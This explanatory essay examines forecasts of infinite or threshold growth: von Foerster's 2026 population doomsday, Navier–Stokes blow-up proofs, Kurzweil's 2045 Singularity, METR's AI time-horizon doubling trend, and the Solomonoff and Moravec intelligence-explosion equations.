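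"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" (1960) proposed cutting the birth rate to about half its level at the time, with families of just over two children, and suggested laws and heavy taxes to do it. This has more or less happened. The global fertility rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. China limited births by law, but in most countries parents had fewer children without being forced to.

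When the date arrived this November, the press mostly treated it as a failed prophecy. UA.News described the model as one in which the population keeps growing exponentially. An exponential model could not have produced the date, because exponential growth never reaches infinity in a finite time.

### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster and his colleagues did not explain in detail how a bigger coalition helps its members survive. The economist Michael Kremer supplied a mechanism in 1993, in *Population Growth and Technological Change: One Million B.C. to 1990*. He started from the fact that an idea, unlike a loaf of bread, is not used up when somebody uses it. If each person has the same small chance of making a useful invention in any year, and everyone can copy it, technology improves at a rate proportional to the population.

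To turn better technology into more people, Kremer assumed, following Malthus, that population rises until income falls to subsistence. Let A be the level of technology and suppose that N people on a fixed amount of land produce A N^α, where α is between 0 and 1 because the land gets crowded. Output per person is A N^(α−1). Holding this at the subsistence level ȳ gives

N = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

The population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology. If α is 2/3, a 1% improvement in technology feeds about 3% more people. If technology grows at the rate gN, where g is a constant, the population's growth rate is gN/(1 − α). This is proportional to N, so the feedback exponent is exactly 2, close to the 2.01 from von Foerster's fit.

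Kremer also ran a test that didn't require fitting a curve. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas separated the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from Europe, Asia and Africa. If more people mean more ideas, the regions that started with more land and more people should have been ahead when European ships reconnected them. Population density around 1500 does follow that order, with the Old World highest, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. However, the test has only a handful of data points, and the regions also differed in which plants and animals people could domesticate.

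The mechanism is a loop in which more people produce more ideas, and more ideas support more people. The second link broke down. In the fuller version of Kremer's model, population growth rises with income while people are poor, then falls once they are rich enough to choose to have fewer children. From then on, new ideas raise incomes instead of population. The population can therefore leave the curve even if more people still produce more ideas, and the 1960 formula cannot predict this change because it contains only N.

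It is not certain that ideas were what drove the loop. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, writes down two equations of the same kind, in which the population's growth rate is proportional to a quantity F and the growth rate of F is proportional to the population. F stands for knowledge, technology, infrastructure and so on. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the population must then follow

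dN/dt = N/T + N²/C

where T and C are constants. While N is small, the first term dominates and growth is exponential. Once N is large, the second term takes over and growth is hyperbolic. After 1700 he identifies F with the burning of fossil fuels, because the carbon dioxide in the air rose in step with the population for three centuries, by about 18 parts per million for every extra billion people.

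Yakovenko remarks that others have reached the same equation by modeling quite different processes. Corsi and Sornette, for example, were describing a speculative bubble, with F as the price of an asset and N as the money invested in it. A good fit is therefore weak evidence of which feedback is at work.

### Other dates and other endings

In a 2001 paper, Johansen and Sornette fitted world population again, along with economic output and stock indices, and found that the fitted curves all became infinite in 2052, give or take ten years. They did not expect an actual infinity either, and read the date as a sign of an abrupt change to a new regime.

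The population data did not single out 2052 as the blow-up year. Yakovenko points out that fits to the data up to 2000, with the blow-up year set to 2030, 2040 and 2050, gave powers of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. All three fits were decent. If the regime in question was accelerating growth, it had ended by the 1970s, some eighty years before the predicted singularity.

Using data up to 2023, Yakovenko finds that no single hyperbola fits all of population history. The population grew exponentially until about 3000 BCE, multiplying by e every 2,800 years. Growth then sped up gradually, following a hyperbola that would have reached infinity in the year 3130. Around 1700 it switched to a second, much faster hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2030.

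Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated in their 1960 paper that Elizabeth I, who died in 1603, could have used their formula to predict doomsday to within 110 years. By Yakovenko's figures, however, someone with good estimates up to 1700 would have been off by about eleven centuries, because what moved the predicted date to 2030 had not happened yet. The two calculations use different estimates and slightly different equations, but it is still hard to believe that the date could have been predicted from the data available in 1603.

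On a plot of one divided by the population, a hyperbola is a straight line heading for zero. Yakovenko's plot runs nearly straight from 1800 to 2000, and then the points veer up away from the axis. To describe the bend he replaces the time left, t* − t, with a quantity that cannot reach zero:

N = C/√((t* − t)² + τ²)

The extra term τ² barely changes the hyperbola far from t*, but near t* it replaces the infinity with a peak of height C/τ. In the best fit, τ is 32 years, and the curve peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and falls to 5.8 billion by 2062.

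Early evidence is against this prediction. If the figure of 8.3 billion is right, the population has already exceeded the predicted peak, four years before that peak is due. The World Bank series that Yakovenko used runs slightly lower than the United Nations' figures, so the difference may not mean much. The growth rate is stronger evidence, because his curve has the population growing at about 0.3% a year in 2026, while UN estimates for the middle of this decade are above 0.8%. The UN projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in 2084.

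The physicist Sergei Kapitza had earlier proposed a different way to remove the infinity. In his version, the yearly increase peaks at t* and the population levels off without falling. Kapitza and Yakovenko start from the same hyperbola and differ only in how they replace its last stretch. The hyperbola does not describe what stops the growth, so it cannot show which replacement is right. Yakovenko's curve falls because the square root he chose is symmetrical about t*, so the curve must go down the way it went up.

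### Whether anything grows super-exponentially

The computer scientist Ed Felten has claimed that almost nothing grows super-exponentially. If that were so, one could dismiss most predicted blow-up dates without examining them, since a quantity that grows exponentially is finite at every date.

World population is a large exception. Starting from Yakovenko's figure of 0.58 billion in 1693, it doubled in about 140 years, then in about 100, then in about 40. Its growth rate rose from roughly 0.04% a year in prehistory to over 2% in the 1960s, whereas an exponential curve has a constant growth rate. The early estimates are rough, but no plausible error in them could account for that increase.

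The next doubling will take about 60 years if the UN is right, and the one after that may never come. So I would keep a weaker form of Felten's claim. Super-exponential growth can go on for centuries, as it did in the human population, and anyone who ruled it out in 1700 would have been badly wrong about the next 250 years. But this growth stopped well before its blow-up date, and no finite quantity could have followed the curve all the way.

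### Fluids with infinite speed

The population formula was an empirical fit, so its failure might be unsurprising. Fluids are a harder case because their equations come from well-tested physics. The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, to a fluid treated as a continuous material with a velocity and a pressure at every point. Engineers use them to model airflow around aircraft, weather and blood flow.

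A blow-up in these equations occurs when the speed somewhere in the fluid grows without limit in a finite time, although the motion began smoothly. Feedback could cause one. When a flow stretches a spinning column of fluid, the column gets thinner and spins faster, like a skater who pulls in her arms. If faster spin also strengthens the stretching in proportion, the spin ω follows roughly dω/dt = ω², the power-law equation with exponent 2. Viscosity, the friction inside the fluid, counteracts this by spreading the motion out, and it acts more strongly on smaller swirls.

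Nobody could prove which effect wins. In 1934 Jean Leray showed that a smooth flow stays smooth for at least a short time, and that a weaker kind of solution, which can have kinks, exists forever. Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work* describes the remaining question of whether the smooth solution also lasts forever. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. A mathematician can settle it by proving that smooth flows always stay smooth (statements A and B in the official version) or by giving an example that breaks down, with a smooth outside force allowed (statements C and D).

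On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof of C and D. An unreleased AI system, running as about 10,000 agents, had found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. For every positive viscosity, OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* constructs a fluid that starts from rest, under a smooth force, and reaches unbounded speed in finite time while its kinetic energy stays below a fixed limit.

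The flow is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches out, which OpenAI compares to spaghetti. Its energy can stay finite because the fast part shrinks. Kinetic energy is proportional to volume times the square of speed, so a core that moves ten times faster in a hundredth of the volume has the same energy.

The outside force might look like cheating, because any fluid motion satisfies the equations if the force is defined as whatever is needed to balance them. It is therefore easy to construct a blow-up if the force may become infinite as well. The hard part is making the huge terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity cancel so exactly that the force stays smooth while the speed does not.

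OpenAI published the proof both as a paper and as code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. In October it emerged that the two versions differ. Lean's check covers only the statement and steps in its own file, and a reader who works through the paper is checking a different argument. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* had treated the problem as settled in September. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize.

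The second claim is that a fluid can start out smooth and blow up without any applied force. It comes from a 79-page paper, written with heavy use of AI, that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted on 20 November. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* calls this stronger than OpenAI's result, and it is, because zero force is the most restrictive case of a smooth force.

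*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) sets out the strategy of building an approximate solution on a computer and then proving that an exact solution lies close to it. The approximate flow is discretely self-similar, meaning it keeps repeating one pattern, smaller and faster each time. In the Navier–Stokes equations, a copy half as wide has to move twice as fast and finish in a quarter of the time. If the first round takes a second, the later ones take 1/4 of a second, 1/16 and so on, for a total of 4/3 seconds. Infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time, just as infinitely many doublings do in a hyperbola.

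Terence Tao, who works on these equations, thinks the paper is readable in a technical sense and its strategy broadly clear, but says it needs more work to become a properly written proof. This proof also has a Lean version. In late November, though, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that the authors had not yet released a numerical certificate the proof depends on, and that nobody outside the project had reported checking whether the Lean file states the real problem. The same article still counted the Poincaré conjecture as the only Millennium problem solved.

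Work on the related Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, has progressed further. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* describes them as a stepping stone to Navier–Stokes. Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a blow-up with a force in September, and OpenAI's agents found one without a force. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu have since written a human-readable proof of blow-up without a force, which has been checked in Lean. Tao ranks it as the best digested of the November results.

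### Why no real fluid gets there

Even if both Navier–Stokes proofs are correct, water in a pipe will not behave any differently. Real water has a finite number of molecules and a finite amount of energy. If all of that energy went into a single molecule, the molecule would still move at a finite speed. The equations have no such limit only because they describe a continuous substance that can be divided forever, so a fixed amount of energy can go into a smaller and smaller mass.

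The self-similar pattern suggests roughly where the description would fail. Each time the width halves, the speed doubles, so speed times width stays the same. This product has the same units as viscosity, which for water is about one square millimetre per second. If the product is about equal to water's viscosity, a core one nanometre wide, only a few molecules across, would move at about 1,000 metres a second. The equations assume a fluid that cannot be compressed, which is reasonable only at speeds well below that of sound, about 1,500 metres a second in water. If the product is a thousand times larger, the core reaches the speed of sound while it is still about 0.7 micrometres wide, so the assumption fails long before the core is only a few molecules across.

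The infinity is therefore a sign that a physicist needs a different model, one that includes compression or follows separate particles. OpenAI similarly describes it as a breakdown in how the equations model the fluid.

The proofs show that at least one smooth arrangement leads to a blow-up, without showing that ordinary flows do or how likely any actual flow is to get close to one. In OpenAI's example, the forces have to balance with a precision that won't occur in a stirred cup.

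### The dripping tap

The equations for a fluid break down at a real, everyday event, the fall of a drop from a tap. Before the drop falls, a neck of water joins it to the water above. Surface tension, the pull that makes a liquid's surface as small as possible, squeezes the neck. The squeeze gets stronger as the neck gets thinner, so the neck thins faster and faster.

A rough calculation gives the speed. Let h be the width of the neck and s the time left before it breaks. The pressure from surface tension γ is about γ/h, and it changes over a distance of about h, so it accelerates water of density ρ at about γ/(ρh²). To close the neck in the time left, the acceleration has to be about h/s². Setting the two equal gives

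h ≈ (γs²/ρ)^(1/3)

For water this comes to about 0.4 millimetres a thousandth of a second before the break, 4 micrometres a millionth of a second before it, and 40 nanometres a billionth of a second before it. The width reaches zero at s = 0. The speed of the water, about h/s, goes from 0.4 to 4 to 40 metres a second and becomes infinite at the same moment. (Viscosity changes the rate in the very last stretch, but the width still reaches zero.)

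Here too the real speed never becomes infinite, because the neck narrows to a few molecules first. But the drop does break off, within about a billionth of a second of the time the equation predicts. The physicist then restarts the calculation with two bodies of water instead of one.

Unlike one over the population, the width of a neck of water can reach zero, because the water can exist as two separate bodies. I think this is the independent reason that the change-of-variable test requires. If some natural measure of a thing reaches a value that is possible in the world, the singular date may mark a real event, even if another measure becomes infinite.

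Phase transitions, which are abrupt changes of state such as melting, are an intermediate case. When certain crystals cool towards the temperature at which they acquire a permanent electric polarisation, their response to an electric field grows like a hyperbola, so one divided by the response falls in a straight line towards zero. In several materials, as Yakovenko notes, the line turns upward just short of zero, much as the population's does after 2000. The response never becomes infinite in these materials, but they still change state close to the temperature at which the line would have reached zero.

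### How early a model fails

If a quantity cannot be infinite, a curve on which it becomes infinite must stop describing it by the blow-up date. That date is therefore the latest the model can fail, not an estimate of when it will fail or when anything else will happen. Even this limit is only as good as the fit, and reasonable fits to the same population give 2026, 2030 and 2052.

How early an equation fails depends on the smallest scale on which the feedback can work. For the drop, that is the size of a molecule, about a third of a nanometre. The neck starts out about a millimetre wide, several million times larger, so the equation fails only at the very end. For the population, the scale is the time people take to grow up and have children. The 1960 formula had a doubling time of 33 years when it was published, already about one human generation, so it was at its limit from the start.

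Yakovenko makes a similar argument from the human lifespan. The population's growth time, the time it would take to multiply by e at the current rate, was 300 years three centuries ago and 200 years two centuries ago. Growth could not keep speeding up once this time was about as long as a lifetime, and in his fit it never falls below 64 years. He noticed the resemblance to a lifetime after getting that number from the fit, so the agreement is only suggestive.

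Von Foerster and his colleagues gave the formula for the doubling time in their 1960 paper and remarked that it shrinks steadily as doomsday approaches. If they had compared it with the age at which people have children, they could have seen then that the curve was about to fail, whatever date it gave for doomsday.

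## Exponential forecasts and where their dates come from

Fitting a hyperbola to data gives a date at which the curve goes to infinity, whether or not that date means anything. An exponential curve stays finite at every date, so when a forecaster names a year from an exponential trend, the year depends on something the forecaster has added. This is usually a level that seems important, but sometimes it is only the point where the chart ends.

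### The knee of the curve

On a linear scale, an exponential curve seems to have a bend, called the knee, where a long flat stretch turns into a steep climb. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil writes that his trends are beginning to reach the knee, which he describes as "the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable".

Suppose a quantity that doubles every two years is plotted on a square chart from 2000 to 2030, with the 2030 value at the top. The line is 0.1% of the way up in 2010, 3% in 2020 and 25% in 2026. It stays close to the horizontal axis for the first twenty years and then climbs, reaching an angle of 45 degrees in 2023, which is as reasonable a place as any to mark the curve's knee.

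A chart of the same quantity from 2010 to 2040, with the 2040 value at the top, has the same shape, but its knee is in 2033. The year 2023, where the other chart has its knee, is now on the flat part, about a third of one per cent of the way up.

Sliding an exponential curve s years sideways multiplies every value by the same number, e^(gs), because e^(g(t + s)) = e^(gs) × e^(gt). Changing the vertical scale cancels this multiplication. Only exponential curves have this property. If you slide a hyperbola ten years sideways, it becomes infinite in a different year, and changing the vertical scale can't undo that.

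The position of the knee also depends on the chart's proportions. On a chart twice as tall, with the same years along the bottom, the curve reaches 45 degrees one doubling earlier, in 2021. On a logarithmic scale, the curve is a straight line with no knee.

Exponential growth still makes the present feel special, because in each doubling time the quantity grows by as much as its whole size at the start. If the world's computing power doubles every two years, the last two years added as much as existed when they began. The same was true two years ago and will be true in two years, so it does not mark a turning point.

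### Kelly's mirage

In "The Singularity Is Always Near", an essay on his blog *The Technium*, Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, calls the singularity "a traveling mirage that moves along with us". If "the singularity" means the part of an exponential curve that looks nearly vertical, he argues, then every chart of exponential growth has one at its right-hand edge, whichever year the chart ends. He imagines Benjamin Franklin (who in fact died in 1790) drawing the graph in 1800 and finding the singularity just ahead of him. Kelly also reprints drawings by Philip Winston of a curve that seems to turn vertical thirty years ahead. When Winston extends the same curve by ten years, the part that looked vertical becomes almost horizontal, and a new part near the new edge looks vertical.

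Tyler had already made much the same point in *The Singularity is Nonsense*. He credits an earlier page by Lyle Burkhead, which has a section headed "Exponential functions don't have singularities!"

The argument holds only while growth is exponential, as Kelly acknowledges. Von Foerster's 1960 population formula also looked steep at the end of every chart, but it reached infinity in 2026 wherever the chart ended. Kelly blurs this difference by writing that exponential growth gives a straight line on a log-log graph, where both scales are logarithmic. Exponential growth gives a straight line when only the quantity has a logarithmic scale. A straight line on a log-log graph is a power law, and a hyperbola is a power law in the time left before its infinity. One of the charts he criticises is of this kind.

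Kelly expects a great change within a hundred years or so, but thinks it will be too gradual for people to notice until they look back on it, as with the beginnings of language. He objects to the idea of a wall at a particular date.

### How Kurzweil gets 2045

Kurzweil gives a particular date, which depends neither on where any chart ends nor on growth becoming infinite. In the book he predicts growth so steep that it will look vertical, but adds that "from a strictly mathematical perspective, the growth rates will still be finite".

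Ray Kurzweil estimates that a computer needs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second to do what a human brain does, so matching all human brains, about ten billion, would take 10²⁶. He expects that in the mid-2040s a thousand dollars will buy that much computing power and the world will spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing. Since a trillion dollars is a billion times a thousand dollars, the machines built in one year would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. He sets the Singularity in that year, 2045.

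Kurzweil's date for the Singularity is a threshold date, the date on which a smooth trend passes a level that someone has chosen as important. Nothing in the calculation makes his multiple of a billion special, since it is just the number of thousands in a trillion. By his figures, a single year's new computers will match all human brains much earlier, in the early 2030s. He declines to call that the Singularity because he thinks it will not yet be a profound expansion of intelligence. Someone who considered parity profound enough could use the same curve to date the Singularity to 2032.

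### What the double exponential changes

Kurzweil's growth is faster than an ordinary exponential, and Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, sets out his reasons as equations. Better technology adds to the world's knowledge, and more knowledge makes for better technology. If each effect is proportional to its cause, knowledge W grows exponentially. Kurzweil then adds a second source of growth. People spend more on a technology as it improves, so the resources N that go into computing also grow exponentially, and

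dW/dt = k N(t) W

The growth rate of W is now kN, which itself rises exponentially, so W is a double exponential. (Sandberg writes the solution as e^(Ct²), which would be right if the resources rose by the same amount every year.)

Sandberg objects that N grows on a fixed schedule, whatever happens to W. If knowledge makes the world richer, some of the extra wealth should go into computing. If N is proportional to any positive power of W, the equation becomes the power-law equation with an exponent above 1, and W becomes infinite on a definite date. So Kurzweil's forecast stays finite because he assumes that N doesn't depend on W. He also has a separate argument for the finite version. He thinks the Internet's value to each user grows only with the logarithm of the number of users.

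The rising growth rate brings Kurzweil's Singularity forward by about eight years, which is a fairly modest effect. He expected a thousand dollars to buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second by about 2020 and 10²⁶ by the mid-2040s, or about 33 doublings in 25 years, one every nine months. When he wrote, he put the doubling time at about a year, and at that constant pace the 33 doublings would take until 2053. On a logarithmic scale the line bends upwards, but it passes 10²⁶ without a break.

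### The chart of milestones

One of Kurzweil's charts does point to an infinity. *Countdown to Singularity* plots major events from the origin of life to the computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both scales are logarithmic, and the points lie close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present.

If the waits on such a line fall tenfold for every tenfold step towards the present, each wait is a fixed fraction of the time left. If that fraction is a third, the next great event is ten years away at thirty years before the present, four months away at one year before, and eight hours away at one day before. Infinitely many great events fit before the zero point, just as infinitely many doublings fit before a hyperbola's blow-up.

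Kurzweil stopped the line about thirty years before the present. Kevin Drum, a writer for the *Washington Monthly*, extended it to the present, and Kelly reproduces the extended version, in which the singularity seems to be happening now.

Kurzweil instead forecast exponential growth. According to Sandberg, he concluded from data of this kind that the rate of paradigm shifts, or fundamental changes of method, doubles every decade. The straight line does not show such growth. On the line, the rate doubles whenever the time left halves, so doubling takes ten years only when twenty years are left, and a billion years when two billion are left. If the rate had always doubled every ten years, it would have been a trillion times lower 400 years ago than it is today. If great events now come ten years apart, they would have come ten trillion years apart 400 years ago, which is hundreds of times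 the age of the universe.

The more serious objection is that a chart like this makes almost any list of milestones converge on the present. Its time scale counts back from the day somebody compiled the list. Because the scale is logarithmic, the period from ten years ago to one year ago gets as much room as the period from a billion years ago to a hundred million years ago. People know far more about recent times, and as Sandberg notes, events close to us may seem more dramatic. A compiler who finds roughly the same number of important events in each tenfold stretch of time will get a straight line aimed at the compiler's own lifetime, whatever the history was. Kelly's story about Franklin therefore fits this chart too, though for a different reason. Unlike an exponential curve, the milestone chart has a special point, which is always at the observer's present.

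Kurzweil tried to answer the charge of cherry-picking by plotting fifteen lists from different sources, among them Carl Sagan and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The lists agree fairly well, but their compilers all lived at about the same time, so the agreement may only reflect a shared point of view. The physicist Theodore Modis, who had collected such lists from a variety of sources, fitted a logistic curve to his data. A logistic curve begins like an exponential and then slows towards a ceiling, and his best fit put the present about halfway up. Kurzweil re-plotted the same data and got runaway acceleration.

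The ancient milestones cannot determine the date. Moving the chart's zero point from today to 2045 changes the distance to an event ten thousand years ago by about 0.2%, which is too little to see on the chart. The date therefore depends on the last few entries, whose importance is hardest to judge.

Gerald Hawkins proposed an equation for "mindsteps", his word for fundamental shifts in human thought, in which the wait between steps is always a quarter of the previous wait. It gives steps in 1543, 1926, 2021 and 2045, and infinitely many more before the end of 2053. The 2045 step matches Kurzweil's date for the singularity, presumably by coincidence. Sandberg reports that Hawkins based the equation on five data points.

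### In defence of thresholds

A threshold can matter enormously even if the trend does nothing unusual when it crosses it. A river that rises by the same amount every hour still floods the town when it reaches the top of the levee, and engineers would be right to forecast the hour even though the graph of the water level has no special point there. Vinge's argument is similar, since he thinks the rules of progress change once machines can design better machines.

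Tyler accepts that there will be noteworthy points ahead, as there were in the past, such as the invention of photosynthesis. But he thinks nobody will ever be able to name the date of the singularity, because human abilities vary and machines overtake people in one skill at a time. In his view, there is no single threshold, and machines have already passed people in some skills.

The best argument for threshold dates is that even very large errors in the threshold change them little. The wait is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings, which grows only with the logarithm of the threshold. Doubling the threshold therefore delays the date by one doubling time, and multiplying it by a thousand delays it by about ten. If Kurzweil's figure for the brain were a thousand times too low, his date of 2045 would move to 2052 or 2053, at nine months per doubling. If he had set the threshold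 at a million times all human intelligence instead of a billion, it would move to 2037 or 2038. The objection that he chose the billion arbitrarily is therefore weak.

An error in the doubling time changes the forecast date much more, because it multiplies the whole wait. Kurzweil's 33 doublings take 25 years at nine months each and 66 years at two years each. His forecast already contains both kinds of error. A $700 graphics card of 2020 could do about 3 × 10¹³ operations per second. If an operation counts as a calculation, a thousand dollars bought slightly less than 1/200 of the computing he expected, a shortfall of about eight doublings. Making up that shortfall takes six years at nine months per doubling. At two years per doubling, it takes sixteen, and all later doublings also take longer.

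A forecaster can also get a date from a change in growth rate. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* equates the Singularity with a rise in world economic growth from about 5% a year to between 70% and 100%, spread over a decade or so in the 2020s, 2030s or 2040s. On a logarithmic scale, this is a bend between two straight lines. The date of the bend does not depend on how the chart is drawn, unlike the date of the knee of an exponential curve.

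The new growth rate is not well supported, though. The essay starts from the claim that farming raised the economy's growth rate about 250-fold and industry raised it about 60-fold. A series of roughly equal jumps would lead to a true mathematical infinity. To avoid this, the essay assumes that each jump is a quarter the size of the one before, so the next is 15-fold and cuts the economy's doubling time from 15 years to one. It uses this pattern because it fits two data points and keeps growth finite.

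### Seven doublings to a working year

METR's time horizon is one of the most discussed exponential trends in AI, and it shows how threshold dates work. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. For each AI model, it then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success on a task to the time the task takes a human. The model's time horizon is the human time at which that curve crosses 50%.

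Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists the results. The horizon was about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. On a logarithmic scale the points lie near a straight line. METR tried a straight line on an ordinary scale and a hyperbola on models released up to March 2025, and found that an exponential fitted much better than either. (Other forecasters have since fitted super-exponential curves.)

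In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview and warned that any figure above 16 hours is unreliable with its current tasks. A working year of 50 forty-hour weeks is 2,000 hours, which is 125 times as long as 16 hours, or almost exactly seven doublings. If the horizon was 16 hours in spring 2026 and doubles every four months, it will reach a working year 28 months later, in the summer of 2028.

Nothing singular happens as the horizon grows. With a four-month doubling time, it grows by just under 0.6% every day, including the day it passes 2,000 hours, when it gains about 11 hours. A week and a half earlier it was about 1,900 hours, and it is hard to see what a system could do at 2,000 hours that it could not do at 1,900.

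The forecast date depends on the chosen level and the doubling time. METR (2026) estimated the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, compared with seven months in its original estimate. The table gives the months needed to reach four levels, starting from 16 hours.

| Task length | Doublings | 89 days each | 4 months each | 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours) | 1.3 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
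| Working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 10 | 14 | 24 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 20 | 28 | 49 |
| Working life (80,000 hours) | 12.3 | 36 | 49 | 86 |

A time horizon that doubles every four months would grow from a working year to a working life, which is forty times as long, in 21 months. If it doubled every seven months instead of every 89 days, every wait would be more than twice as long. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January figures, put growth at about tenfold a year, or one doubling every three and a half months. It predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) takes up a large share of spending on computing.

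The starting point is uncertain too. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and at four months per doubling that range spans 15 months. Only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in METR's January suite had measured human times, and METR estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to include uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, or about five months. The doubling time, which matters most for forecasting a date, changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, the post could not test for one bias that could change the doubling time, because METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people.

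It is also unclear whether each doubling is equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The models passed through this easy range on the way to their present scores, so some of their early speed may have come from the scale. Outside that range, difficulty is close to linear in the logarithm of time, so the next seven doublings are more alike than the earlier ones were.

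The threshold also means less than it seems to because, as METR explains, the horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI system can work alone. The human in the comparison is more like a new hire than an experienced employee, because the tasks require no background knowledge of a project. The tasks are also well specified, and a computer can check the answers. Solving a thousand one-hour problems doesn't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do it in an hour. A 2,000-hour horizon would therefore mean a 50% chance of completing a clearly defined, checkable project that takes a capable newcomer a year, but much of the work people do in a year is not so clearly defined or easy to check.

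METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a story from MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on work that needs judgment than on coding. METR also had models design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

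In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam compares the trend with records of real work inside AI companies. Naam cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the best models available in November could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If task length doubled every four months from 16 hours in April, it would reach about 54 hours in November, so Todd's estimate is two or three months behind the trend, well within the uncertainty.

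The company records are much further from the benchmark trend. AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks that take people about nine minutes at Google and, after Naam's adjustments, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. The benchmark trend implies task lengths 41 and 33 times greater at the same success rate. Naam grants that "even a 100-fold difference is only 7 doublings", which is the best defence of the threshold dates he is attacking. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months if each doubling takes four months.

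But the defence assumes that both quantities grow at the same rate, and Naam finds that the gap is widening. From June to October, OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolated benchmark. Going from 16 minutes to 2,000 hours, a working year, takes about 13 doublings. The real-work horizon would get there early in 2031 if it doubled every four months, or in 2034 if it doubled every seven.

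## Models of AI and the economy in which growth becomes infinite

A few models of AI and economic growth express the feedback loop behind Good's intelligence explosion as an equation whose solution becomes infinite at a finite date. That date depends heavily on how quickly the modeller assumes one improvement leads to the next.

### Solomonoff's artificial scientists

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Ray Solomonoff (1985) measured time from the point when a machine can do the work of a computer scientist and such machines are cheap enough to buy by the thousand.

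Let c be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with the human community counted as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and let R be the yearly spending on machines. Then

dc/dt = R x

d(ln x)/dt = A c

In the upper equation, spending adds machine scientists. In the lower one, the growth rate of computing power per dollar, x, is proportional to the number of scientists working on it. Solomonoff set A to 0.173 so that x doubles every four years when c is 1, his estimate of the pace in 1985. Once machines have doubled the size of the community, x doubles every two years.

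Combining the equations gives

dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

Apart from the constants, this is the power-law equation with a feedback exponent of 2, so c becomes infinite on a definite date for any positive R. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as many machine scientists as there are human ones, and Solomonoff calculated that c would become infinite in 4.62 years. He gave 11.11 years for a tenth of that spending and 21.51 years for a hundredth, so cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long. An exact solution gives 4.52, 11.00 and 21.38 years, so his figures are one to two months too high.

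He also estimated that, with ten million dollars a year to spend from 2025, the infinity would come in about 2036. He based this on a guess that hardware with the power of a brain cost ten million dollars in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would have cost 100 billion dollars then and would cost 100 million forty years later.

Solomonoff did not believe the infinity would occur. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean that the equations break down nearby, and that "infinity is a bit high", but he thought a hundredfold growth of the community in those eleven years very likely. Even a hundredfold growth requires his equation to hold until six weeks before the infinity, when computing power per dollar is doubling every two weeks. The community reaches ten times its starting size fourteen months before the infinity, when the doubling time is about five months. Engineers would have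 to design new chips, build the factories and sell the products within those doubling times.

### Moravec's versions

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) modeled the world's knowledge, W, and the speed of computers, V, without including money. He assumed that each equal addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed by the same factor, so V = e^W. If people add to knowledge at a steady pace, V grows exponentially, as in Moore's law for computer chips. If computers do all the work, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to V, and V follows a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite time.

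In the version he thought most realistic, people keep working at their steady pace while computers add more and more:

dW/dt = 1 + V, which gives V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1)

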